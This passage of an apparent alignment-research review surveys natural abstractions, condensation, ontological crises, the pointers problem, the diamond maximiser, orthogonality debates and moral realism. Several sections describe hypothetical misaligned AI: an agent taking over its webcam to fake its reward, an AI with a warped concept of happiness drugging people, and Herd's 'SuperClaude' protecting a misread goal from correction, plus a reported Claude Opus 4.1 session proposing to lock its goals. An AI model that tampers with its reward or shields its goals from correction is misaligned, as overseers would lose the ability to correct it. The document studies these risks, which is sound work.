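When Erik and colleagues wrote, the theorems supported few of these claims, and they advised readers to rely on other evidence. One complaint was that the results concerned infinite limits. The Telephone theorem, an early result, describes what information survives as it passes along an endless chain of variables. But information about a gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away and is lost in noise long before it reaches another galaxy, so a useful theory has to work at intermediate distances. Another complaint was that several results existed only as sketches. The 2025 paper largely answers both complaints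 by giving full proofs, with explicit error bounds, for two finite parts of the world.

It does not answer the objection that the definitions depend on the choice of variables. Erik and colleagues describe two particles that are always on the same side of a line. If we record each particle's position, we can work out the side from either one. But we can equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Then we can work out the side only from the centre of mass, so the information is no longer redundant. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the world into X1 and X2. This is reasonable for two chunks of gas, but an alien ontology might begin with a different division.

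The theorems also don't cover how a mind encodes its information. Erik and colleagues give the example of a one-way permutation, a scrambling procedure that is easy to carry out but practically impossible to reverse. In information theory, the scrambled version still contains all the information in the original. Bob's latent might likewise determine the temperature even though nobody could practically compute the temperature from it. The 2025 paper also measures translation in bits of uncertainty, so it doesn't close this gap.

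The most important gap for step 2 is that nobody had proved that training or evolution produces minds with these concepts. Wentworth and Lorell offer only an intuition that they should. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains the dependence between two parts, so a predictor with limited capacity should tend to use it. It is also the largest quantity that can be worked out from either part alone, so it should be useful to systems that must still work when some of their inputs fail. A reviewer of the 2023 critique suggested that a proper answer would have to draw on learning theory, which studies how much data and computation learning a concept takes.

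Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, studies world models instead of single concepts. A transducer is a model with hidden states that takes in actions and outputs predicted observations. He proves that for some simple behaviours, transducers that produce the same behaviour have no common core that they all map onto, even approximately. This is a version of Quine's point that allows for small errors. Under mild further conditions, models that behave similarly do have an approximate common core if their form is more restricted, for example if the current state, action and observation together determine the next state. Cifuentes suggests that neural networks may tend to take such forms, which could help to explain the similarities that researchers have measured between networks, but he does not prove that they do.

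### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat developed condensation, a rival account of shared concepts. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains it with the example of an information desk. Clerks keep reference notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions, and the clerk fetches every notebook that has any of those tags. The aim is for the clerk to fetch as little text as possible.

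Suppose visitors ask about fluids and about animal populations, and both subjects require differential equations. If the notebook on each subject explained the equations, the clerk would fetch the explanation twice for a visitor who asked about both. It's better to put the explanation in a third notebook with both tags. Filing the answers efficiently therefore means putting shared ideas in their own notebooks, which play the role of concepts. Ordinary data compression doesn't separate ideas this way, since it can shrink everything into a single unreadable block.

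The information in the answers sets a lower limit on how much text the clerk must fetch. A condensation is perfect if it reaches this limit for every set of questions. Eisenstat proves that any two nearly perfect condensations of the same questions have concepts that nearly correspond.

*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) explains how the two theories are related. In a perfect condensation, any one of the answers that a shared notebook serves must be enough to recover the notebook's contents, which closely resembles the redundancy condition. The agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case in which a single notebook holds everything the answers have in common.

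The general case is more useful for a concept such as health, because natural latents lump together everything that two parts share. In the summary's example, 36 data points fall into four clusters, and the clusters fall into two groups. A good condensation has separate latents for the centre of each cluster, the centre of each group and the shape that all the clusters share. Similarly, a condensation of health might separate infection from heart disease and put inflammation above both. The guarantee is weaker, though, because two perfect condensations must share only each concept taken together with all the broader ones above it. They may still divide the information between levels differently.

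Demski is enthusiastic but lists several limitations. Some sets of questions have no condensation that is even approximately perfect. The theory accounts for the effort of fetching information but not the effort of computing with it. It also assumes that visitors ask several questions at once and that clerks fetch every tagged notebook, and he finds these assumptions hard to justify except by the results. He also reports that Eisenstat wants a theory of what different minds have in common that doesn't assume there is one correct way to represent the world.

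### Convergent abstractions

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) gives a more modest explanation of shared concepts. On this view, learners form the same concepts when they have similar data and similar pressures, above all the pressure to compress what they know. If any of these conditions changes, their concepts may differ. In the same way, sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes because both had to swim fast through water, although their ancestors looked very different. Squid also had to swim through water, but they had no backbone and evolved a different shape.

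According to the essay, some concepts are likely to be shared more widely than others. Aliens in our universe should discover arithmetic and the concept of a solid object. If they learned from human data, they should also acquire "chair" and "promise".

Its main evidence of fragility comes from image classifiers. A standard classifier trained on photographs recognises apples much as people do. But an attacker can add noise that a person barely notices and make the classifier label the apple a toaster with high confidence. The classifier's concept of an apple matches ours on ordinary photographs but diverges quickly when someone searches for images that exploit the difference. A team led by Fort trained classifiers to give consistent answers to the same image at several resolutions. These classifiers were much harder to fool, and the changes that still fooled them made sense to people. For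 example, the attack turned an elephant into a dinosaur by colouring it green and adding spikes.

The essay raises the concern that an AI's concept of goodness might resemble the first classifier's concept of an apple. Some people think that Claude Opus 3, a language model made by Anthropic, acquired a fairly general concept of good from its training. If that concept is natural, giving such systems more responsibility looks safer. If it is only convergent, it could agree with ours in almost every case anyone checks and still fail once a powerful system optimises for it. The essay leaves open which is true.

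A commenter objects that the pressures that matter are close to universal, because every mind has to predict well with limited time and memory. If those pressures are enough to make concepts converge, convergent abstractions differ little from natural ones. If convergence takes more than that, the hypothesis is weaker and less interesting. The classifiers are some evidence against this objection, since they also had to predict accurately with limited resources, yet their concepts came close to ours only with an extra constraint. But they had only one narrow task, and a system that had to predict much more of the world might have met that constraint without anyone imposing it. The same commenter guesses that "good" as humans know it is not a natural abstraction, though it might be one for a mind whose task is to predict humans.

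Other comments dispute whether "similar" has any objective meaning. Colours that are close together on one standard scale can be far apart on another, so a learner's clusters depend on its measurements. A defender of natural abstractions replies that information theory avoids the problem, because relabelling the data reversibly preserves the information in it. This reply works if we relabel X1 and X2 separately, but not if the new description mixes them, as the centre of mass mixes the positions of two particles.

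### An AI that needs no human concepts

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth writes that if natural abstraction basically fails, as he takes Yudkowsky to expect, a 99% probability of catastrophe is reasonable. In the comments, he gives the example of an AI that models the whole world directly as quantum fields. Like the molecule-by-molecule simulation in *Alignment By Default*, the AI's model contains people, but the AI never uses their concepts to think. To hold a conversation, it simulates what would happen after each sound it could make and picks the one with the best results. It could pass an exam by predicting which marks on the paper would lead the examiner to award points.

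The natural latent theorem does not rule out this machine. A complete simulation mediates between any two parts of the world, so it determines the temperature of every gas, as the theorem requires. But the machine might never calculate a temperature. To give it an instruction about people, we would have to specify people in terms of quantum fields. This is the most extreme form of the problem of encoding. It blocks step 4, because training can't attach a goal to a concept the system doesn't use.

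One commenter doubts that this matters. If the machine can predict what people would say, it can work out what they would count as a "company" or as "accepting" a plan, and act accordingly. Another replies that this works while the machine has a real person's answers to predict, but that once it acts unsupervised, it has to rely on whatever stand-in for human approval it learned in training. A stand-in defined in terms of quantum fields might match a person's judgement only in the situations that training covered.

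No computer could run such a simulation, and Wentworth says he is playing devil's advocate. His more realistic worry is that a human concept might be very long when translated into the system's own terms, so training would need great precision to instil it.

Yudkowsky suggests that an AI might lack reflective concepts such as "easy to understand", because ease is not a feature of the environment and the AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort. Part of the evidence for such a concept lies inside the mind that uses it. Alice and Bob would then not be observing the same X1 and X2, as the proof requires, so it would not apply.

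Several commenters reply that a person's effort and values are still facts about that person, which an outsider can learn to predict without sharing them. One argues that any efficient model of human behaviour will include human values as fairly explicit variables, because predicting what people do takes little computation if the model treats them as pursuing goals. He adds that we have little reason to expect the AI's own values to relate to those variables in any desirable way.

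## What happens to a goal when the concepts it is stated in change

The theorems about shared concepts compare two minds at one moment. An AI that keeps learning must also translate between its own earlier and later concepts, and its goal may depend on that translation. Suppose the health service's system starts with a model in which every resident is either well or ill, and its goal is to keep the number of ill residents low. It then discovers carriers, who feel fine but infect other people. Its new model has three kinds of resident, but its old goal assigns a value to only two. The system can't decide how much effort to devote to carriers until something settles whether they count as ill.

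This is a small ontological crisis. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) proposed a procedure for resolving such crises. He notes that defining the goal in terms of the agent's own sensor readings would easily avoid them, since these stay the same whatever the agent comes to believe about the world. He rejects this approach because an agent's builders want it to change the world, and a sensor reading is only a proxy for that change, one the agent might manipulate.

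### De Blanc's corridor

De Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. A table T gives the probability that an action will take the agent from one state to another, and a table A gives the probability of each sensation in each state. The programmer has given every old state a utility, U. When the agent adopts a better model, de Blanc looks for a map f that gives, for each new state, the probability that it corresponds to each old state. The utility of a new state is then a weighted average of the old utilities:

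U_new(s) = Σ over old states o of f(o | s) × U(o)

He chooses f on the principle that two models of the same reality should be able to simulate each other. This requires a second map, g, from old states to new ones. To predict the effect of an action from a new state, the agent can translate that state into old terms with f, apply the action in the old model, and translate the result back with g. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar sensations. De Blanc therefore picks the f and g that make this total as small as possible (the products read from right to left):

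Σ over actions [D(T_new ‖ g T_old f) + D(T_old ‖ f T_new g)] + D(A_new ‖ A_old f) + D(A_old ‖ A_new g)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. It is zero when they are identical.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program searched ten times for the best pair of maps, each time from a random starting point. The best f it found was as follows.

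| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the agent wanted to be in a single old cell, that cell's row gives the agent's utilities for the new cells. The bottom row gives 1 to the new right end and 0 to everything else, so the agent walks to the right end, as its programmer would surely want.

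De Blanc tries only this goal, but the same table shows what would happen to others. Suppose the goal had been to stand in the old second cell. The new second cell would then have a utility of 1 and the new third cell 0.503. The old second cell was one step from the left end of the four-cell corridor and two steps from the right, but in the five-cell corridor the second cell is one step from the left end and the third is two steps from the right. Which of them the programmer would want depends on why they chose the old cell. They may have wanted the agent beside a light switch just inside the left door, or at a safe distance from a hazard on the right.

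The procedure doesn't take those reasons into account. Its 0.503 measures how closely the third cell resembles the old second cell, but the agent will treat it as a measure of how good the third cell is. For example, the agent would rather stay in the third cell than attempt a move that had a 50% chance of reaching the second cell and otherwise left it somewhere worthless.

The right end translates cleanly because the agent can see when it is there. The middle cells all look alike, so only their distances from the ends distinguish them, and those distances changed. No map could make the two models match exactly, since crossing the corridor takes three steps in one and four in the other. If the agent steps right from the new third cell, it will certainly arrive in the fourth. But De Blanc's maps, which work through the old model, give the fourth cell a probability of only 36% and the right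 end almost 50%.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and notes that it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. He presents the paper as a way to open the problem to others.

### The pointers problem

De Blanc's programmer wrote the original goal in an ontology that both the programmer and the agent could inspect. But if an AI is supposed to promote human values, the original ontology is in people's heads. Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that human values are about latent variables in people's world models, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness.

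These variables seem to refer to real things. Wentworth wants strangers, including those he will never meet, to be happy and not just look happy. But "a happy stranger" is still an item in his model of the world, and some items in a model refer to nothing, as they would if someone sincerely wanted ghosts to be happy. Wentworth's pointers problem is to say which things in the world, or in an AI's model of it, might correspond to the variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means.

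He shows that several obvious ways of teaching values to an AI run into this problem. Suppose an AI shows people pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People give a low rank to worlds where the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but they don't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news. It would then have learned what affects people's estimates of how good a world is, instead of what makes a world good, which is what they wanted it to learn.

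To rank the AI's actions, people would have to foresee the consequences and have concepts for describing them. A medieval farmer could not usefully rank two plans for genetic engineering. If we instead watch what people do, we learn little about how much they value things they can't affect.

The AI also has to choose between the person's model, which will lead it to make the person's mistakes, and its own, which may lack the variables the person cares about. If those variables are natural latents, the AI can avoid this dilemma, because any model that makes the same predictions and explains the dependence between the parts can express them. Wentworth thinks even an alien would recognise the pattern that "tree" refers to, but he does not expect that of "ghost".

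Even an AI that knows there are no ghosts may be unable to simply ignore them, because people's other values can depend on believing in them. In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Demski (2021) extends the example to a society whose members explain honesty, diligence and loyalty to their families as ways of keeping their ancestors' ghosts happy. If they learned that there were no ghosts, they might keep all these values and drop the explanation. They might instead give up everything the ghosts had justified and live for pleasure and beauty. Or they might go through their values one at a time, keeping those they would have held anyway. Demski adds that they might not trust their first reaction. An AI that predicted this reaction perfectly and acted on it could still do something they would reject after more thought.

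Demski's other example, depression, is closer to the health service example. Many psychologists think depression is a set of problems that reinforce one another, though people talk about it as a single hidden condition. An advanced AI might model each of those problems in detail and have no variable for depression. If people ask it to cure depression, it could go wrong by persuading them that they are cured, or by using their cruder model and giving them poor treatment.

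Wentworth proposes finding the most faithful translation between the two ontologies. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, and suggests that the AI should instead use estimates that people would regard as tracking depression better than their own. Similarly, a patient might trust a brilliant psychiatrist more than themselves to judge how depressed they are. This works as long as people agree on what would count as a better understanding of depression. It helps much less with the ghosts, because people who have just lost the idea that organised their values may have no settled view of what a better version would be.

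### The diamond maximiser

Human values are vague, so the trouble might come from the values themselves rather than from translating them into new concepts. *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky 2015) separates these two possibilities by using a goal that seems perfectly precise. The task is to specify an agent that, given vast computing power, would make as much diamond as possible, measured by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

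*Ontology identification*, an Arbital article about this task, starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter designed. Like Solomonoff's learner, AIXI considers every program that could be generating its observations. One of these programs might contain a model of the world accurate to the atom, but AIXI treats the program as a black box that outputs predictions. Nobody knows how to search an arbitrary program for the part that represents diamonds. If we rewarded AIXI for seeing pictures of diamonds, it would take control of its own webcam to show itself those pictures.

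We could instead allow the agent only hypotheses that describe the world as classical atoms, with carbon as a basic type. It could then count diamonds in any world it imagined. But the real world is not made of classical atoms, so the agent couldn't consider the true hypothesis. After it observed quantum experiments, its best remaining hypothesis would be that an enormous computer made of classical atoms was simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to make more diamond in the imaginary world outside that computer.

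The agent's forecasts of what the webcam will show could be excellent throughout, so it would not learn from prediction errors that its goal had stopped referring to anything real.

A person who wanted diamonds could learn nuclear physics without this difficulty. They would decide that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would still want diamonds. *Ontology identification* calls this step utility rebinding and reports that nobody had proposed a formula for it, even for an agent with unlimited computing power. A practical AI would probably need to rebind its goal long before it discovered new physics, because it might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds while its understanding of physics stayed the same.

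Even a sensible rebinding leaves open questions. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two extra neutrons. Whether it should count as carbon depends on what the diamonds are for. The article compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once we describe people in terms of brain regions and mental abilities, we can say exactly how chimpanzees differ from us, but we still have to decide how much those differences matter. Anyone who writes a precise new definition of "person" makes that decision, whether or not they notice. The health system's carriers are a similar case.

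If translating a goal involves value judgements, a procedure that learns only facts can't make the translation on its own. In the discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a participant asks where the information about values would come from if an AI learned the translation from people's answers to purely factual questions. Another replies that it would come from assuming there is a true boundary for the AI to find. De Blanc's procedure relies on a similar assumption. It learns only about the corridor, and it produces 0.503 because de Blanc assumed that the best simulation is also the right translation.

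### Whether reality corrects goals

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in the institute's *AGI Ruin* (2022) that learning improves beliefs but not goals. In his view, questions about what the world is like have close to a single answer, and prediction errors push a system towards it. The question of which utility function to have has no such answer, and many goals would survive an agent's own reflection. Nor can training correct a goal that fits the training cases but differs from the intended one elsewhere, because that goal causes no error during training.

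His colleague Rob Bensinger develops this with the diamond example. Suppose an AI wants to calculate digits of pi but believes that making diamonds is the best way to get the chance. It will behave just as a true diamond maximiser would, so training can't select against it. Bensinger also argues that an AI gains many abilities together, because better reasoning helps with almost any task, but gaining them doesn't make it value diamonds. Finally, an AI that has learned part of the goal, such as liking carbon atoms, is under no pressure to like them in the form of diamonds, whereas an AI with half the skills it needs has a reason to acquire the rest.

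One of Bensinger's critics disputes the last point, arguing that a model that has learned never to lie will get a bad rating the first time it should have lied to protect someone from the Nazis, so training will push it from the simple principle towards the full one. As with the doctors' ratings, though, this works only for faults that the trainers recognise, whereas events will contradict a false forecast of the weather or the stock market even if nobody was checking it.

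A harder problem for the argument is that many goals contain beliefs. A system whose goal is to please the villagers' ancestors must have a model of those ancestors. If that model leads it to expect better harvests after offerings, its forecasts will fail, and it may learn to drop the ancestors from its model of the world. The evidence that changed its beliefs has then also affected its goal, which it can no longer pursue in its original form.

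A change in concepts doesn't determine what replaces a goal stated in the old ones. A system that kept the ancestors' rules, one that abandoned them and one that kept only some could all forecast the harvest equally well. The same is true of depression. Better psychiatry might show that no single condition explains a patient's sleeplessness, despair and loss of appetite, but that wouldn't determine how much lost sleep is worth accepting for relief from despair.

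Instrumental goals, which an agent pursues only as a means to something else, are different. If the health system wants patients to take a certain drug only to prevent strokes, it will abandon that goal completely when evidence shows that the drug doesn't work, because it still wants to prevent strokes.

Yudkowsky's argument therefore needs a qualification, because learning can eliminate goals whose objects don't exist and can force an agent to make a goal more precise. The argument still holds for the choice among the remaining goals. The health system, for example, could settle on any of several accurate definitions of "ill".

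### Whether goals drift as understanding grows

If learning can force an agent to revise its goal, the revisions might tend in some direction. Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis holds that they do, but that they don't lead every intelligent agent to the same goals. Taylor argues against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which says that an intelligent agent with a given goal need not be any more complicated or harder to build than the goal itself requires.

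One of Taylor's arguments starts from ontological crises. She argues that intelligence and goals will be correlated, because more intelligent agents have more realistic ontologies and agents state their goals in terms of their ontologies. For example, paperclips are a natural thing for a mind of roughly human intelligence to want, but they look more and more arbitrary to a mind that thinks in terms of fundamental physics. Taylor finds de Blanc's solution to these crises unsatisfying and doubts that a satisfactory one exists.

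She also argues that we can't cleanly separate an agent's values from its beliefs. Suppose an ambulance manager thinks there is a 20% chance of a flood. One plan would save three people if there is a flood, and the other would save one person if there isn't. The expected numbers saved are 0.6 and 0.8, so the manager chooses the second plan. Another manager puts the chance of a flood at one third but cares half as much about lives lost in floods as about other lives. With that weighting, the plans score 0.5 and about 0.67. Both pairs are in the ratio 3 to 4, and the two managers will agree about every such choice, so we can't tell from their decisions which one has the odd belief and which has the odd values.

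We could tell them apart by counting floods over many years. The argument is therefore strongest for beliefs that no observation can test, which many moral questions seem to involve. Taylor models these beliefs on logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements through a kind of betting market. Two versions of the algorithm may settle on different probabilities for statements that can never be proved or disproved, though each version keeps adjusting those probabilities as it runs, to fit its other beliefs. Taylor suspects that an intelligent agent's values behave similarly, becoming more orderly with reflection without converging on one answer.

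Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, commented that this changes little in practice. If mature superintelligences could end up with different values, and only some of those values would be acceptable to us, it matters as much as ever which superintelligences we build.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, set out a more pessimistic argument in 2024, though he did not claim to endorse it. As AIs become more intelligent, they find more compressed representations, as physicists do when they replace many observations with one law. An AI also represents its goals, so those should become more compressed too. The simplest goals are ones like filling the universe with copies of some tiny pattern. If the argument is right, a system's goal gets worse as its understanding improves, which is the opposite of step 5 in the argument for good goals.

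A critic replied that a goal is not a description of the world, so it need not become simpler when the agent's descriptions do. Instead, the critic argued, the agent reinterprets the goal in its new concepts as faithfully as it can. Ngo answered that the line between goals and beliefs is blurred. He thinks that in people, wanting something is often much like being deeply convinced that it would be good, and that people try to simplify their moral convictions as they simplify their other beliefs.

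De Blanc's corridor illustrates both positions. Translating the goal of standing in the old second cell made it more complicated, because the new version gives different positive values to two cells. A system under pressure to simplify might then drop the 0.503 value and aim only for the new second cell. That depends on whether training, or the system's own reflection, simplifies goals as well as world models, and Ngo supports the idea that it would only with an analogy to human thought.

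Other commenters doubted that the trend is towards simplicity. A more intelligent agent may represent a given thing more compactly, but it also represents many things that a simpler agent can't. A dog has more complex goals than a single-celled organism, and a great mathematician wants to prove theorems that most people couldn't state.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), an essay by the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace, argues that we should expect the minds that win out under competition to value intelligence itself. It draws on the philosopher Nick Land, who holds that such minds come to want things like resources and greater capability for their own sake, though most people regard these as means. Lumpenspace accepts that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could exist but denies that we should expect one to emerge. To go on wanting paperclips, a mind would have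 to keep translating between its own understanding of physics and the human concept of a paperclip, resist improvements to its motives and hold off rivals that had no such burden. Lumpenspace adds that minds that value intelligence itself might not care whether people survive.

Much of this argument depends on how much work translation takes, which the essay does not estimate. It may not take much. A paperclip maximiser would need the concept of a paperclip to compare its plans, but it could do most of its physics, engineering and strategy without that concept. The essay itself concedes that such a mind could pursue science and computing power for as long as they were useful.

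Critics made several other objections. One argued that orthogonality, even in its strong form, is about which minds a skilled designer could build, so showing that some minds would lose a competition doesn't refute it. He added that researchers who accept orthogonality already discuss ontological crises at length. Another asked readers to imagine becoming more intelligent while trying in good faith to keep making diamonds. This critic argued that they would meet crises but could still end up doing any of many different things with the universe. A third pointed out that ants are enormously successful, and that a world of cheap, fast-copying programs might favour huge numbers of simple agents over a few brilliant ones.

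According to the essay, the real crux is whether one AI could gain control before competition has had time to act, and then keep its goal fixed. It argues that the AI would still have to become more intelligent to hold on to power. But an AI can need intelligence to keep control without valuing it for its own sake. The essay also lists findings that would count against its argument, such as increasingly capable models that keep their exact training goals through large changes of ontology.

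### Wrong concepts and missing motives

All these arguments assume a system that already has a definite goal. In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, Soares (2023) points out that developers might not manage to build such a system. He describes two AIs that behave identically in training, telling people jokes, buying them flowers and listening to their troubles. The first cares about "making people happy", but its concept of happiness differs from ours. When it becomes powerful, it locks everyone in well-defended cells and fills them with opiates. The second never cared about happiness. It had a mixture of desires for other things, such as energy and memory, which happened to produce kind behaviour in training. When it becomes powerful, the balance of those desires shifts, and it uses the universe's resources mostly for those other things.

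Soares expects the first AI, if it is intelligent enough to be dangerous, to know that people don't mean opiates when they talk about happiness. He worries that it could have two separate concepts, one that it learned by observing how people use the word "happy" and another that training had attached to its motives. Learning would improve the first without changing the second. A health system could likewise explain faultlessly what doctors mean by "healthy" while choosing treatments by a cruder standard that had once earned good ratings.

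The second AI has no single concept that learning could improve. Soares compares it to our ancestors, whom evolution selected strictly for passing on their genes. They wanted food, sex and many other things, and had hardly any concept of genetic fitness, so the later invention of condoms didn't result from a mistaken concept of it.

Some commenters doubt that the distinction is sharp. One argues that an odd concept of happiness and a mixture of desires are both just wrong goals, and that whether something counts as a single clean goal depends on the ontology of whoever is describing the system. This is a fair objection to the classification, but the two cases still call for different repairs. Developers would need to better link the goal of the AI with the odd concept to a concept it may already have, while for the AI with mixed desires they would have to create a motive that training never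 produced.

An AI might also notice these problems in itself. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (Herd, 2025) describes "SuperClaude", a hypothetical future language model that is sincerely helpful, harmless and honest. It works on long projects, so it constantly asks what each task is for. When it finishes a product review, it recalls that a user asked for the review and may then ask why it does what users ask. Its developers have trained it to clear up uncertainty about its goals, and it is very uncertain about its highest ones.

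Herd thinks this reasoning could lead to many different conclusions. SuperClaude might decide that it should be helpful as its makers intended. It might decide that "helpful" means following any suggestion in the text it is working on, whether or not it came from a person. Or it might conclude that harmlessness comes first and requires forcing people to be safe. It might test an interpretation by asking what its goals would imply if it ran the world, a question far outside its training.

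How SuperClaude uses the answer depends on what already motivates it, which is why Soares's distinction matters here. If it cares about what its makers meant, discovering that training gave it a different standard gives it a reason to correct itself, but if it cares about the standard training gave it, the same discovery might give it a reason to protect that standard from correction.

Herd once hoped that an AI would stabilise its good goals on its own. An agent with several goals eventually realises that they compete for its time and that its future self might abandon some of them, which gives it a reason to rank its goals and protect the most important ones. He now thinks the AI would probably examine its goals before protecting them, and so might make a misreading of them permanent.

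In September 2025, Herd could find no experiments that directly tested what happens when models reason at length about their own goals. The closest was a 2024 study by Lucassen and colleagues, which tested whether models moved sensibly from a subgoal back to the goal it served. In a test session Herd ran himself, Claude Opus 4.1 spontaneously came up with the idea of preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals. One conversation is weak evidence about what a model would do, but it shows that a model of that generation could already produce the line of thought that worries Herd.

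## Whether good and bad are concepts that any accurate mind would share

An AI that examines its own goals, as Herd imagines SuperClaude doing, might ask whether they are good. What it can find out depends on what "good" means. Suppose a doctor in the health service wants to tell a frightened patient that a drug has no side effects, because otherwise he will refuse it and die. The service's AI correctly predicts that the lie will save him and that he will never find out. Whether the lie would be good could still be a question about any of the following:

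- A fact independent of all minds. The lie could be wrong even if everyone approved of it, just as a number can be prime even if everyone thinks it isn't.
- A pattern in how social creatures cooperate. Groups that depend on trust may do worse when their members lie, whatever species they belong to.
- A summary of what certain people want. The city's residents may or may not want doctors to tell such lies.

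An AI that has to predict the residents needs a fairly accurate idea of what they want, but a mind that never deals with them doesn't, so we have no reason to expect every accurate mind to have this concept. Having the concept also doesn't give the AI a motive to please anyone, just as an accurate concept of health didn't give the insurer's model a motive to heal people. The argument for good goals is more promising if good and bad are independent facts or widespread patterns, because any mind could in principle discover those.

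### Moral facts and the motive to act on them

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks. But if the wrongness of a lie makes no observable difference, a mind could make perfect forecasts without taking it into account. Realism therefore supports a shared concept of good only if powerful minds also reason well about matters that don't affect their forecasts.

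The critic of orthogonality who asked whether a superintelligence would realise that some things are not worth doing thinks any accurate mind would share the concepts of good and bad. This critic puts the probability of moral realism at about 85% and that of the orthogonality thesis near 50%. The critic's main argument compares morality with mathematics. An AI could hardly take over the world without knowing calculus, and the facts of calculus, like moral facts, can't be seen or touched. If general reasoning can discover mathematical facts, the critic argues, it would be odd for it to fail only with moral ones, just as it would be odd for a brilliant biologist to reject evolution. The critic adds that people evolved to reproduce but can reflect on their instincts and overrule them.

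The comparison with mathematics is imperfect because failed forecasts will reveal an AI's mistakes in arithmetic but not its mistakes about whether a kind lie is wrong. False arithmetic also leads to contradictions, while a false moral view may be consistent. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), a post on a philosophy blog, argues that there are surely several consistent moral views, and that agents who reflect by making their beliefs more coherent could reach any of them, depending on where they started. If so, an AI would need the right starting points as well as intelligence to find the moral truth.

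An AI that found the moral truth would act on it only if it also cared about it. The strong form of moral internalism holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something must have some motive to do it. Externalists think a person can make the same judgement and have no motive to act on it. Olle Häggström, who writes on AI risk, has argued that if internalism is true, and there are moral truths that we can know, a superintelligence would be moral, because it would know these truths and knowing them would motivate it.

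In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung accepts strong internalism for the sake of argument but denies that it guarantees a moral superintelligence. He considers amoralists, such as a professor of ethics who gives excellent moral advice but has no inclination to follow it. Internalists usually admit that such a professor could exist, and deny only that the professor's "ought" expresses a genuine moral judgement. Similarly, an AI might say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalism would imply that the AI had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but that would not make the AI any less dangerous.

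Dung's reply is also a problem for the claim that every accurate mind has the concept of good. If having the concept requires some inclination to act on it, an AI could predict every moral judgement people make and still lack the concept. If it doesn't, the AI could have the concept and ignore it. Either way, accurate prediction doesn't give the AI a motive to act morally. Many internalists hold a weaker view anyway, that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and an AI might be neither.

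Another argument is that intelligence and moral ability develop together. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to the world's ethical features and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. He draws partly on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. Dung grants that a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers ever written. But if its only final goal is to make paperclips, it has no reason to adopt the goals those papers recommend, because it would then make fewer paperclips.

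This reply assumes that only an agent's existing goals can motivate it, which the critic of orthogonality denies. On the critic's view, a fully rational person who saw that pain on a Tuesday is as bad as pain on a Monday would start to care about both. Dung thinks that anyone who wants to refute the orthogonality thesis must show that certain abilities require certain goals. So far, the evidence from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, suggests that they don't. Developers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward, including meaningless ones, and some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever because that earned points. Dung concedes that nobody knows whether a system could learn the broad, real-world competence of a superintelligence from just any reward.

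Philosophers have reflected on these questions at length, so their opinions are some evidence of where reflection leads. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers. Among specialists in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true, about 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26% favoured anti-realism. On internalism, 41% were in favour and 45% against. Häggström's argument needs both realism and internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% of the specialists would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real share is probably lower.

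A two-thirds majority for realism is well short of agreement. It also concerns only whether there are moral facts, so a realist who thinks the doctor must lie and one who thinks he must not would both count towards the 65%. People who believe in moral facts may be more likely to make a career of studying them, which would raise the figure. A survey from a single year also can't show whether opinions are converging.

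### Evolution and moral truth

If there are moral facts, an AI would most naturally start learning about them from people's moral judgements. Evolutionary debunking arguments cast doubt on this source. Dale and Saad explain these arguments with a thought experiment inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that he once received a pill designed to make him believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but he no longer has a good reason to hold it, because the pill would have had the same effect if the belief were false.

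Debunkers think natural selection affected our values in much the same way. Joyce argues that moral thinking evolved because it helped people cooperate, so we can explain why people have moral beliefs without supposing that any of those beliefs are true. Sharon Street, another philosopher, sees no reason to think that knowing moral truths would have helped our ancestors reproduce, and concludes that our values are extremely unlikely to match those truths. Accurate beliefs about cliffs, by contrast, did help our ancestors survive and reproduce.

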